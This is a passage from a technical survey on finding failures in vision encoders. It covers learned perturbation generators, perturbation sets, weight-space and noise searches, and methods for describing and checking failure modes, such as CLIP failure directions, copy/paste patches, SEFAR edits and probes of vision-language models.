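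The left side is the best universal perturbation, and the right side is the best separate search for each image. Finding no failures with a generator is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than finding none with a per-image search. But a change that a generator finds has already worked on many images, so it is more likely to work on new ones.

An early example, *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), used a network to turn a random pattern into one universal perturbation against an already trained model. Most later designs instead supply difficult training images that the network under attack learns to handle.

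### Viewmaker and its distortion budget

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give two altered copies of one image similar embeddings, and copies of different images dissimilar ones. People usually design the alterations by hand, choosing crops, blurs and colour changes. Tamkin, Wu and Goodman (2020), in *Viewmaker Networks*, replaced them with a network that learns alongside the encoder. Both networks work on the same loss. For two copies *i* and *j* of one image, it is

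$$\ell(i,j)=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where *s* is the cosine between two embeddings, *τ* is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. The encoder's steps lower the loss. The viewmaker's steps raise it, either by driving the two copies of one image apart or by making different images look alike to the encoder.

The viewmaker *V* receives an image *X* of width *W* and height *H* with *C* colour channels, together with random noise *δ*. It produces an altered copy in four steps:

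1. Generate a perturbation *P* of the same shape as the image.
2. Rescale *P* so that the absolute values of its entries add up to the budget.
3. Add it to the image.
4. Clamp every value to the range from 0 to 1.

$$P=V(X,\delta),\qquad P\leftarrow\frac{\varepsilon\,CWH}{\lVert P\rVert_1}\,P,\qquad X'=\operatorname{clamp}(X+P,\,0,\,1)$$

For images of 32 by 32 pixels, Tamkin and colleagues set *ε* to 0.05. A colour image of this size has 3,072 values, so the budget is 0.05 × 3,072 = 153.6 units, where one unit changes a single value from black to white. The viewmaker can spread this evenly, changing every value by 12.75 of the 255 brightness levels, or use it all on 5% of the values. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same *ε* would be enough to turn a black square of 50 by 50 pixels white.

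The rescaling always makes the perturbation as large as the budget allows, even where a smaller one would do more harm. The clamp can then shrink it, because a pixel that is already white can't get any brighter.

The viewmaker's outputs vary because it receives noise as an extra channel at the input and again before each residual block. The loss encourages the viewmaker to use this noise, because otherwise the two copies of an image would be identical, their cosine would be 1, and the encoder would match them easily.

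Tamkin and colleagues trained a small ResNet-18 in this way on CIFAR-10, fitted a linear probe, and tested it on CIFAR-10-C.

| Alterations used in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewmaker | 84.5 | 71.4 | 13.1 |
| SimCLR's hand-designed set | 86.2 | 77.1 | 9.1 |
| Both together | 86.3 | 79.8 | 6.5 |

The hand-designed set includes blur, brightness and contrast changes, which are also in the test, so its lead over the viewmaker is expected. Adding the viewmaker with a smaller budget of 0.01 raised accuracy mainly under noise and frosted-glass blur, and slightly lowered it under contrast changes.

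Another experiment, more relevant to searching for failures, replaced the viewmaker with Gaussian noise of the same total size. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 fell from 84.5% to 52.0%, so learned perturbations were far more useful for training the encoder than random ones of equal size. However, the encoder had adapted to the viewmaker throughout training, and the experiment did not test what a viewmaker would find in an encoder that was already trained.

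### Perturbation sets learned from pairs

The viewmaker can produce any pattern within its budget. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) first learned the search space from examples and then searched it, to keep the search close to real corruptions.

Their tool is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, one part of it receives a clean image *x* together with a corrupted version of it, and compresses the difference into a short code *z*. A decoder *g* then rebuilds the corrupted image from *x* and *z*. The loss rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises codes that stray far from a normal distribution whose mean *μ* and spread *σ* another part predicts from the clean image alone. After training, the decoder defines the set of allowed perturbations:

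$$S(x)=\big\{\,g(z,x)\ :\ z=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,u,\ \ \lVert u\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\big\}$$

Drawing *u* at random gives a random corruption, while gradient ascent on *u* gives the most harmful one the search can find. The radius *ε* is the perturbation budget.

Wong and Kolter trained the model on CIFAR-10 images under twelve of the fifteen standard corruptions at the highest severity, leaving out the three kinds of noise. To check its coverage, they searched the learned set for the closest member to each real corrupted test image. The mean squared difference, which they call the approximation error, was 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical error of about 18 brightness levels per value, so the set contains a reasonably close match for most real corruptions. The set also contains images much less like a given corrupted image, with the farthest differing from it by 0.17,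 or about 105 levels. Wong and Kolter point out that such a large distance isn't necessarily a fault, since two legitimate corruptions of one image can also be far apart.

They then trained classifiers with the set and compared them with one trained directly on the corrupted images. The last two columns give accuracy on the worst code that a gradient search finds within a given radius. About half of the real corrupted images have codes within a radius of 3.9, and about three quarters have codes within 10.2.

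| Training | Clean (%) | Twelve corruptions (%) | Three held-out corruptions (%) | Search, radius 3.9 (%) | Search, radius 10.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random draws from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst cases from the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

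(The paper's running text gives 17.8% for training on corrupted images at radius 3.9, but its table has 37.2%.)

The learned set improved on plain augmentation by almost three points on the corruptions it was learned from and by nearly five on the held-out ones. The held-out corruptions were Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation, three of ImageNet-C's four extra types. Gaussian blur closely resembles the defocus blur in the training data, so this is a mild test of generalisation. Training on random draws from the set also did as well on every average as training on worst cases, and the two differed only when tested with the search for worst cases.

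For someone testing a model, the second row matters most. This classifier was trained on all twelve corruptions and scored 87.7% on them, but its accuracy fell to 37.2% under a search of the space around and between them. Real corruptions may never produce some of the images that caused this drop, and Wong and Kolter offer only example pictures as evidence that these images look reasonable.

The radius determines which kinds of corruption are included as well as how strong they are, because each kind occupies its own range of distances from the centre. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but excludes fog, frost, snow, elastic distortion and frosted glass. An encoder that passes at a small radius has therefore been tested on only a few kinds of corruption, not on mild versions of all of them.

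A set learned from standard corruptions can interpolate between them but has little chance of containing lens flare, so finding new kinds of failure requires new image pairs. Wong and Kolter built a second set from about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and used it to test networks that label the material of every pixel. A network trained on all the lighting conditions scored 45.2% on real lighting changes and 27.1% under a worst-case search at the full radius. A network trained on worst cases scored 41.7% and 35.4%, respectively. ImageNet-ES, which photographs the same pictures repeatedly under different camera settings, would supply similar pairs for camera faults.

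### Searching the weights of an image-to-image network

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, needed no pairs. Their method, AdA, takes an existing network that turns images into images, for example one that enlarges or compresses them, and looks for small changes to its weights that make the output hard to classify. If *c* is this network, *φᵢ* are the weights of its layer *i* and *δᵢ* is the change to them, the search solves

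$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(f(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\,y\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2}{\lVert\phi_i\rVert_2}\le\nu\ \text{ for every layer } i$$

where *f* is the classifier and *L* its loss. With *ν* at 0.015, no layer's weights may change by more than 1.5% of their overall size. Each image gets its own search by projected gradient ascent, so AdA saves no computing time over a pixel search. What it changes is the kind of damage. A shift in one weight affects the whole picture, which tends to produce changes of colour and texture where a pixel search would produce faint noise. Variety comes from the separate searches and from using several networks.

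Calian and colleagues tried four networks on CIFAR-10 and trained a classifier with each. Their mCE on CIFAR-10-C is the average error, without division by AlexNet's error. The last column is derived from their results.

| Network whose weights the search changes | Clean error (%) | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 8.8 | 29.4 | 20.5 |
| U-Net, which fills in missing parts | 7.4 | 23.1 | 15.7 |
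| EDSR, which enlarges images | 6.6 | 15.5 | 8.8 |
| VQ-VAE, which encodes images compactly | 21.7 | 26.8 | 5.1 |
| CAE, which compresses images | 24.8 | 29.2 | 4.3 |

EDSR almost halved the error, from 29.37% to 15.47%, while CAE left it practically unchanged at 29.15%. The classifier trained with CAE still lost the least accuracy to corruption of all five. Its error was high because it already misclassified a quarter of the clean images.

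The cause is how each network alters an image before the search begins. CAE and VQ-VAE discard fine detail, which EDSR preserves. Calian and colleagues suspect that this loss severely distorts images of 32 by 32 pixels even when the weights hardly change. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, measured by the usual AlexNet-weighted mCE, VQ-VAE did slightly better than EDSR, at 78.3 against 79.6. CAE was still worst at 86.4. Using all four networks gave 75.0, compared with 82.4 for ordinary training.

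The same effect would produce false findings in a test of a frozen encoder. If a compression network with its original weights already lowers the encoder's accuracy by ten points, the measured success of a search over the network's weights would include those ten points. The tester has to run the images through the unchanged network first and count only the further drop in accuracy.

The network also limits which perturbations the search can find. Calian and colleagues tried to reproduce each CIFAR-10-C corruption by adjusting the weights of EDSR or CAE, and scored the match with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images. The average score was 0.91 for EDSR and 0.84 for CAE, but both networks reproduced brightness changes and snow poorly. A search using either network would probably miss even a serious weakness to overexposure.

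### Learned noise, and learned snow and rain

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) built a generator that takes Gaussian noise, not the image, as input. Four layers transform the input into noise with a different distribution. A fixed limit bounds the output's overall size, and the loss rewards errors by the classifier. Because the layers process each pixel separately, the generator can't draw shapes or patterns and can learn only how often each noise value should occur.

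The first stage of the method searches for noise that fools an ordinary, already trained ResNet-50 whose weights stay fixed. Rusak and colleagues measured how much noise it took to make the classifier wrong on the median image. Gaussian noise needed a Euclidean length of 39.0, uniform noise 39.1 and the learned noise 16.2. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, these lengths correspond to a typical change of 26 brightness levels for Gaussian noise and 11 for the learned noise.

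Engineers can rarely describe a generator's output, but a histogram of this one's noise values contains everything it has learned. Anyone can draw new noise from the histogram and add it to new photographs. The result suggests that none of ImageNet-C's noise types is close to the worst noise a given classifier might meet, though the learned distribution would matter in practice only if a sensor produced it.

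The second stage trains the classifier and the generator against each other. The generator got stuck on one distribution, a problem that testers should expect too. Rusak and colleagues therefore trained a new generator from scratch at regular intervals, which they describe as crucial. They also kept old generators and mixed noise from them back into training so that the classifier would not forget it. Without this replay, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%.

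Training with the learned noise worked only slightly better than training with well-tuned Gaussian noise. On the twelve ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise, accuracy was 42.3% with ordinary training, 47.1% with Gaussian noise and 47.7% with the learned noise.

In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) test more directly what the search contributes. They used a generator that had learned to add bad weather to pictures of traffic signs. A short code controls how the weather looks, and a severity setting serves as the bound. They then trained small classifiers on the generator's output, choosing the codes in different ways. The table gives accuracy on the heaviest snow and rain in the test.

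| How training chose the code | Snow (%) | Rain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| Worst of ten random draws | 76.2 | 59.5 |
| Ten gradient steps | 75.8 | 62.8 |

All these classifiers beat ordinary training, which scored below 70% in snow and 57.9% in rain. The learned weather model evidently helped, but it is much less clear that searching it did. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared the best random-draw version with the best gradient version over five training runs each, measuring accuracy and how well the classifier's confidence matched its accuracy. Of the four differences, only the one in rain accuracy was statistically significant, with the gradient version scoring 70.2% and the random-draw version 66.1%. Both versions had trained on milder weather than those in the table, so a larger search space didn't help in rain either.

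Five runs on 32-by-32-pixel images can't establish that the methods are equal. For snow, the confidence interval allows a difference of up to about two points either way. A method that is good enough for training may also not be good enough for testing. One random draw per image may be plenty for training a classifier to handle rain, yet miss the rare streak that hides a stop sign, which is the kind of failure a search is meant to find. The result does show that a search in a learned space needs to be compared with random draws from the same space before any benefit is attributed to the gradients.

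### What has to change for a frozen encoder

A brief literature search found no study that trained a perturbation generator against DINOv2, DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. The nearest work, from security research, is *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023). It produces a universal perturbation or patch against pre-trained encoders that output only feature vectors, and reports that the attack caused errors in downstream tasks without any knowledge of their data.

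AnyAttack, which *VisInject* (2026) describes and reuses, starts with a frozen CLIP encoder, which turns a chosen target image into 768 numbers. A decoder, trained without task labels, turns those numbers into faint noise to add to another photograph. *VisInject* limits the noise to 16/255 per pixel value. AnyAttack shows that a generator can work from the features of a frozen modern encoder, but it is designed to imitate a target that the attacker picks, and a survey of an encoder's weaknesses has no such target.

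The designs for robust training need different amounts of alteration before they can serve as tests.

| Design | What its loss rewards now | What a test of a frozen encoder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Viewmaker | Copies of one image that the encoder fails to match | A comparison with the clean image, a separate reward for variety, and freedom to spend less than the budget |
| Learned perturbation set | Faithful copies of real corruptions, then classifier errors | The same search on a new objective, with pairs at the encoder's image size |
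| AdA | Classifier errors | A new objective, and a first measurement with the unchanged network |
| Noise generator | Classifier errors | The first stage alone, with a new objective and several restarts |
| Snow and rain model | Classifier errors | The same search on a new objective, and a weather model for larger images |

The new objective can be the loss of a probe, or the displacement *D* relative to the typical distance between classes. For a viewmaker with two noise draws *δ* and *δ′*, and with *x* subscript *δ* for the altered image, one workable form is

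$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb E_{x,\delta,\delta'}\Big[D(x,\,x_\delta)+\lambda\,D(x_\delta,\,x_{\delta'})\Big]$$

The first term rewards moving the embedding away from that of the clean image, the second rewards two draws that move it to different places, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The encoder's weights stay fixed, but training the generator still requires backpropagating through the encoder, so each step would take a lot of compute with a model the size of DINOv3's largest version.

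Image size is a bigger gap in the evidence than the choice of loss. The robustness results above come from 32 by 32 pixel images, except for those from the lighting set and the ImageNet experiments with AdA and learned noise. None of these studies shows that a viewmaker finds anything useful at 512 by 512, where it would control 256 times as many pixels.

### Collapse, destroyed content and overfitting

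The second term in that objective discourages collapse, in which the generator outputs nearly the same pattern whatever the image or the noise. In the original viewmaker, the encoder keeps learning, so any one pattern soon loses its effect and the generator has to change. A frozen encoder doesn't adapt, so without this term the generator can keep producing the first pattern that works. The tester then has a single finding, a universal perturbation that took a lot of compute to produce. Rusak and colleagues had trouble with stuck generators, which suggests that the risk is real even when the classifier does adapt.

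A tester can easily detect collapse by computing the cosine similarity between perturbations for different images, and between perturbations for the same image under different noise. If both averages are close to 1, the generator is producing only one pattern. Training several generators from different random starts helps, as it did for Rusak and colleagues.

Another remedy is to reward variety, which Bayrooti, Goodman and Tamkin (2023) tried in *Multispectral Contrastive Learning with Viewmaker Networks*. Their Divmaker is trained without an adversary, using a loss that pulls the embedding of each altered copy towards that of the original image and pushes the copies' embeddings apart. Encoders trained with Divmaker scored slightly below those trained with a viewmaker on four tests with satellite images that have many colour bands, but higher on ordinary colour satellite photographs (71.7%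 against 67.6%). Only the push is useful for finding failures, since a copy whose embedding stays close to the original's is by definition one that the encoder handles well. Bayrooti and colleagues measured the quality of the trained encoders, so whether rewarding variety reveals more failures in an already trained encoder remains untested.

Destroyed content is harder to detect, because the encoder's failure can be mistaken for a successful perturbation. At the full radius, Wong and Kolter's lighting search began to cast dark shadows over the objects in the scene. When Tamkin and colleagues applied viewmakers to recordings from wearable sensors, a budget of 0.5 gave 91.3% accuracy at recognising twelve activities. A budget of 2.0 left nothing in the recordings for the encoder to learn from, and accuracy was 9.1%, about chance.

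Calian and colleagues guard against this by measuring the SSIM between the clean and altered images and shrinking the weight changes when it falls too low. This works for damage spread over the whole picture but much less well for local damage, because SSIM is normally averaged over small windows. If a generator paints over 5% of an image and leaves the rest untouched, the SSIM is still roughly 0.95, but the painted area is large enough to hide a distant pedestrian. A tester who allows local changes therefore needs people to look at a sample of the failures.

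A budget can also be too generous even when the image's content survives. The viewmaker's usual *ε* of 0.05 permits a larger average change than the 8 levels at which pixel searches already defeat ordinary encoders. With enough capacity, the viewmaker would probably defeat any of these encoders by spreading faint noise across the picture, which would reveal as little as the pixel searches do. Restricted designs, such as a noise generator that treats pixels separately or a decoder that has learned only real lighting, are more promising because they can fail, which makes their successes more informative.

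Finally, a generator may learn its training images instead of the encoder's weaknesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, argue that universal attacks lose effectiveness because they fit one fixed model and one fixed set of images, so the researchers vary both during the search. Someone testing a single frozen encoder has no reason to vary the model, but overfitting to the images is still a problem, especially for a generator, which has far more weights than a universal perturbation has pixels.

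A displacement objective needs no labels, so the generator can train on a stream of unlabelled photographs and use each one only once, which helps limit overfitting. The tester then measures the damage on images not used in training. If accuracy falls by 40 points on the training images and by 10 on the new ones, the tester reports the 10-point drop as the finding.

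## From failing images to named failure modes

A search returns images on which an encoder fails. A failure mode is a pattern that somebody can describe and reproduce, so more work follows once the search has ended:

1. Collect the failures, keeping only images that the encoder handled correctly before the change.
2. Group those that seem to fail for the same reason.
3. Describe each group in words or physical settings.
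4. Make or find new images that fit the description, without using the search.
5. Check that the encoder fails on them more often than on comparable images.

Lens coefficients already have names, such as coma, whereas pixel changes usually can't be taken past the third step. Most of the methods below were built for a case in between, where a person can see what an image shows but not which part of it caused the error.

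For the last step, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, use a simple criterion. If *D* is all the images of a class and Φ is those that match the description, the description is correct when

$$\text{accuracy on } D-\text{accuracy on } \Phi>\tau$$

where *τ* is the smallest gap worth reporting. They estimated each gap from up to 40 matching photographs and 100 photographs of the class. With samples of that size, accuracies of 50% and 70% give a gap of 20 points with a margin of error of about 18. A tester who checks twenty false descriptions should also expect about one to pass a 5% significance test by luck. When the description concerns a perturbation, the tester can compare the same photographs with and without it, which reduces the noise.

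### A failure direction in CLIP space

Saachi Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, automate the grouping and the description. They take held-out images of one class, such as cats, and mark each as classified correctly or incorrectly. They embed the images with CLIP and fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates the two sets with as wide a margin as possible. For an embedding *v*, it computes

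$$h(v)=w\cdot v+b$$

Low values of *h* indicate likely errors, and *w* is the direction that separates easy images from hard ones. The better the separator predicts errors on held-out images, the more consistent the failure pattern.

CLIP places text in the same space, so a caption can be scored too. Let *r* be the embedding of a plain caption, "a photo of a cat", and *c* that of a more specific one, "a photo of a white cat on grass". The score is

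$$h\!\left(\frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}\right)$$

Subtracting *r* leaves what the extra words add. The caption with the lowest score becomes the name of the failure. For a classifier trained on part of CIFAR-10, the captions selected this way described white cats on grass and black dogs. As a check, Jain and colleagues compared test images and found that the classifier was less accurate on those closest to each class's hard caption than on those closest to its easy caption.

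They also tested the method on failures they planted. They removed three quarters of the images of one animal or object type from each of CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories, for example most of the beavers from "aquatic mammals". The caption naming the reduced type ranked first in 80% of the categories, compared with 20% for guessing among the five types.

Their test with image noise is closer to the subject here, but its result is weaker. They added Gaussian noise to 10% of the ImageNet training images and half of the validation and test images, then trained a ResNet-18. It classified 48.9% of all test images correctly and 43.0% of the noisy ones, which implies 54.8% of the clean ones. Noisy images therefore made up about 56% of the errors, only slightly more than their 50% share of the test set. Even so, the images that the separator ranked as hardest were noisy more often than those on which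 the classifier was least confident. But the hardest images were not always noisy, and for the tench, a fish, some seemed hard because the fish was in a strange position. The experiment did not test whether a caption could name the noise.

Failures found by a perturbation search are easier to analyze because every failing image has a clean original. Discarding images that fail even when clean removes many of the oddly placed fish. Subtracting the clean embedding from the perturbed one would also remove much of the photograph's content, although Jain and colleagues did not try this.

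The separator should not use the features of the network under test. When Jain and colleagues used the classifier's own features, the ranking closely followed the classifier's confidence and added little to it. A test of CLIP therefore needs a different image-text encoder for the captions. Some perturbations transfer between such encoders, so they may disturb the second one as well.

The method also finds only one direction per class, so it may merge two unrelated weaknesses. It picks captions from a list written by people, so it can only describe failures that the list covers. The CIFAR-10 list combined colours with places and positions, so a classifier that failed on blurred cats would still have received a caption about colour or place.

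### Captions that fit by accident

A caption can contain both the true cause of a failure and unrelated details. In another planted test, Jain and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old faces from young ones, using data in which most old faces were men's. The three hardest captions for the class "old" all described a young woman, with an oval face, heavy make-up or brown hair. "Woman" is the planted cause, but the oval face was not part of the planted bias, and "young" contradicts the label of every image in the class.

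A caption can also describe most of the failures without describing images that usually fail. Jain and colleagues studied chest X-rays of patients without an effusion, a build-up of fluid. Some X-rays were AP radiographs, in which the beam enters from the front. These made up 38.2% of the class but 55.4% of the errors, and the classifier got 12.6% of the whole class wrong. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{AP})=\frac{P(\text{AP}\mid\text{error})\,P(\text{error})}{P(\text{AP})}=\frac{0.554\times0.126}{0.382}\approx0.18$$

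The same calculation gives 9% for the other X-rays. "AP radiograph" is a useful finding because the error rate is twice as high for these images, but the classifier still gets 82% of them right.

Jain and colleagues suspect that the cause is the position hospitals use for X-raying patients too ill to stand. But the images that the separator flagged as hardest also looked blurrier and darker, so a tester could easily have named the failure "blur". Blurring and darkening the other X-rays would help to tell which is the cause. If their error rate stayed at 9%, blur would not be the cause.

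Johnson and colleagues measured how often such descriptions mislead people. They showed 15 participants 40 groups of images, most of them made by two algorithms that cluster an object detector's errors. They then tested the resulting 180 descriptions on new photographs. The number of images in a group that matched a description did not significantly predict whether the description was correct. Participants also described the same group in different ways. Their descriptions were still correct more often for the clustered groups than for random errors, so clustering helps, but a description that seems to fit needs testing.

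### Searching inside an image generator, then pasting

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, make the search itself produce something describable. They don't change pixels directly. They change the internal activations of BigGAN, a network that generates images, and insert the result into a photograph as a patch covering at most one sixteenth of it. The search looks for one change *δ* that works across photographs *x*, distortions *t* and positions *l*:

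$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb E_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\Big]$$

Here *A* builds the patched image, *C* is the classifier, *L* is low when *C* outputs the target class, and *L_reg* penalises fine, noisy patterns. A generator trained on photographs tends to produce object-like shapes, so a person may be able to tell what the patch shows.

In one case, Casper and colleagues searched for patches that make a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies. The patches they found contained coloured circles. This suggested that the network associates a bee next to coloured balls with flies, but the patches might have worked through a hidden adversarial pattern instead. To test this, they pasted an ordinary picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". They had not optimised the traffic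 light's pixels, so a hidden adversarial pattern cannot explain the change.

The evidence shows that such failures exist but doesn't establish how common they are. For each attack, Casper and colleagues show the six images out of 50 on which pasting had the largest effect, and for most attacks they tried up to ten natural patches. They call the evaluation a proof of concept. A stricter evaluation would report the results for all 50 images and also paste unrelated objects of the same size in the same place, because covering part of a bee with anything makes the bee harder to recognise.

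Later work automated this process. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses embeddings to find natural images to paste, and reports hundreds of easily described weaknesses in an ImageNet classifier. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) reports that copy/paste attacks are much easier between similar classes, such as bee and fly, than between dissimilar ones.

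A linear probe can replace the classifier when the encoder is frozen. Pasting suits failures caused by objects and textures, but other failures can be tested in a similar way. If a search suggests that an encoder fails under coma or a colour cast, the tester should apply that effect to new photographs, using standard formulas and none of the search's output.

### SEFAR and edits to one property at a time

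In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) start with words and produce the images afterwards. They first state a rule that the system should follow, for example that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane. An expert then lists properties that should make no difference and arranges them as trees. For example, "vehicle in front" branches into colour and type, and colour branches into black, green and blue, with room for unlisted values.

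In each round, a diffusion model that edits images from written instructions changes one property in images where the system obeys the rule. The method runs the system on the edited images and records every violation. A vision-language model then describes how each failing image differs from its original, and a clustering step merges phrases such as "blue" and "dark blue". The most frequent differences become the properties to test in the next round. In this way, the method added teal cars to a list that had contained no teal.

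A difference may be common among failures simply because the editor often makes it. The next round guards against this by testing each property separately and measuring its failure rate. Mozumder and colleagues tested each property 1,000 times, using ten edits of each of 100 starting images.

| System and rule | Property changed | Tests that failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle is green | 39.7 |
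| | Vehicle is blue | 11.3 |
| | Vehicle is a truck | 10.5 |
| | Vehicle is a green truck | 25.5 |
| Driving: do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Lighting | 29.1 |
| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7 |
| | Lighting and pole together | 51.3 |
| Mars rover: detect big rocks | Dust storm | 2.4 |

The table only partly supports Mozumder and colleagues' conclusion that combined changes amplify a system's weaknesses. Green trucks caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general. If lighting and the pole caused failures independently, changing both would produce a failure rate of about 48%, close to the 51.3% observed. The named properties also leave many failures unexplained. When the editor could change the whole background, more than 90% of the tests of the left-lane rule failed, far more than for either property alone.

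On average, 16.3% of the tests exposed a failure. This average excludes several combinations in which the first round found no failures, including background changes under four of the driving rules, so it describes only the systems' weak spots.

The greater risk is that an edit changes more than intended. An edit meant to paint a car green might also dim its brake lights or make it look farther away. Mozumder and colleagues used automatic checks to test whether the situation described in the rule was still present, and found it in 93.4% of the edited images. This shows that there was still a car close ahead in those images, but not that only its colour had changed.

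The same editor repainted cars blue, and only 11.3% of those tests failed, so a side effect common to all repainting can't explain the 39.7% failure rate for green. A direct control would be to repaint each car in its existing colour with the same editor and count the failures, just as a test with AdA should first run the unchanged network. A tester could also recolour the car with an ordinary image program, which doesn't change pixels outside the car's outline, or collect real photographs of green cars. Real photographs avoid editing errors but bring back accidental associations, because green vehicles may more often be tractors or army trucks. A failure that appears in both edited and real images is much more likely to depend on the named property.

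SEFAR targeted a driving network, an object detector and a terrain-labelling network. To apply it to a frozen encoder, a tester would replace "obeys the rule" with "the probe gives the right answer".

### How to count discoveries

Kanishk Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, train one vision-language model to ask questions that another answers wrongly. The answering model stays fixed, and a third model judges whether each question is valid and each answer correct. The questioner learns by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Its reward is

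$$R=\lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{meaning}}+\delta_{\text{wording}})\,V\,(1-C)-\lambda_2\,(1-V)$$

*V* is 1 for a valid question, and *C* is 1 for a correct answer. One *δ* term is larger when a question differs in meaning from earlier successes on the same image, and the other is larger when its opening words are rare. *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are weights. Rewarding variety guards against collapse, as it would in a perturbation generator.

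To count the skills each method covered, Jain and colleagues had a model label every valid question with the skills needed to answer it. They pooled the labels from all methods and clustered them into one shared list, which keeps a method's count from rising when the same skill appears under several names. They counted a skill for a method only if more than 20 of that method's questions required it. The first three rows below compare methods, and the last two show changes to the reinforcement-learning set-up.

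| Questioner | Valid questions answered wrongly (%) | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 109 |
| ConMe, an earlier prompting method | 39.9 | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.6 | 126 |
| Same, without the rewards for variety | 66.7 | 108 |
| Same, with four questions per image instead of two | 42.8 | 137 |

The paper's conclusion describes the result as 126 failures, against 109 for the best baseline. But the paper defines these counts as the number of skills the questions covered, whether or not the model answered wrongly. The count also depends on how many questions are asked, since doubling the questions per image raised it from 126 to 137. The failure rate alone would be a worse measure, because the questioner with the highest rate covered fewer skills than an untrained one.

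Two versions of the method, one with earlier training on known failures and one without, together found 11 skills that none of the four baselines found. The baselines found six that both versions missed. Failure rates averaged about 50% on the 11 skills and 28% on the six, so the skills only the method found were also the more serious ones. However, the version that covered 126 skills found only nine of the 11. At least one baseline found each of the other 117, so if the same cut-off applies throughout, the four baselines together covered at least 123. Running all four would therefore remove most of the lead over any single baseline, though it would take more questions.

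The judgements behind these figures are also imperfect. In a check of 1,200 answers, human judges agreed with the automatic judge about failures 75% of the time.

### Encoder or language model

A vision-language model's wrong answer does not always come from its vision encoder. The encoder's output passes through a projection into a language model, which can ignore or misuse correct information. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) gives the example of a model that is shown a blue banana and answers "yellow". Across ten models, the visual evidence could be read from the internal activations about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong.

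Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimate how common this is for questions about colour, material and shape. They trained a probe to detect whether a model's internal image representations contain evidence for the correct answer. When the model answered wrongly, the probe found this evidence in 84.4% of cases for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which the reinforcement-learning study also used.

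A probe can find evidence that isn't there, so they also ran it on images with the relevant object obscured. Under an assumption about how the probe behaves on such images, the true share *μ* of errors with unused evidence satisfies

$$\mu\ \ge\ 1-\frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing once the object is obscured}\mid\text{error})}$$

This gives at least 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The probe reads image representations inside the language model, before the question can influence them. Any evidence it finds there must have come from the encoder, but missing evidence could have been lost in the encoder, the projection or the language model's early layers. The encoder could therefore account for at most 22.5% of these errors for LLaVA and 39.0% for Qwen. These figures are for ordinary photographs, and the encoder's share may well be larger under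 perturbations that damage its embeddings.

A tester can locate a failure by probing each stage of the system separately. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan et al., 2025) compares probes on the encoder's output, the projection and the language model's output. Suppose a system misreads traffic signs under coma. The tester trains a probe to recognise the signs from the encoder's output on clear photographs, then tests it on the same signs with and without coma. If the probe's accuracy collapses under coma, the encoder's output has changed in a way that damages sign recognition. If the probe still works, the fault is more likely in a later stage, and retraining the encoder may not help.

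The probe needs controls against both underestimates and overestimates. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) tests probes on the vision encoders of six vision-language models and includes a matched set of images that the models do use properly. The probes scored between 0.86 and 0.91 on that set, so their lower scores on the problem images were not due to the probes being too simple. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrains each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to find the chance-level score. Even a chance-level score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because those probes read an average over the image, which can hide details that individual patch vectors still contain. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that probes can also overstate how much a model relies on an image unless the tester removes the image and checks that the probe then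 fails.

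## Perturbation tests of video encoders

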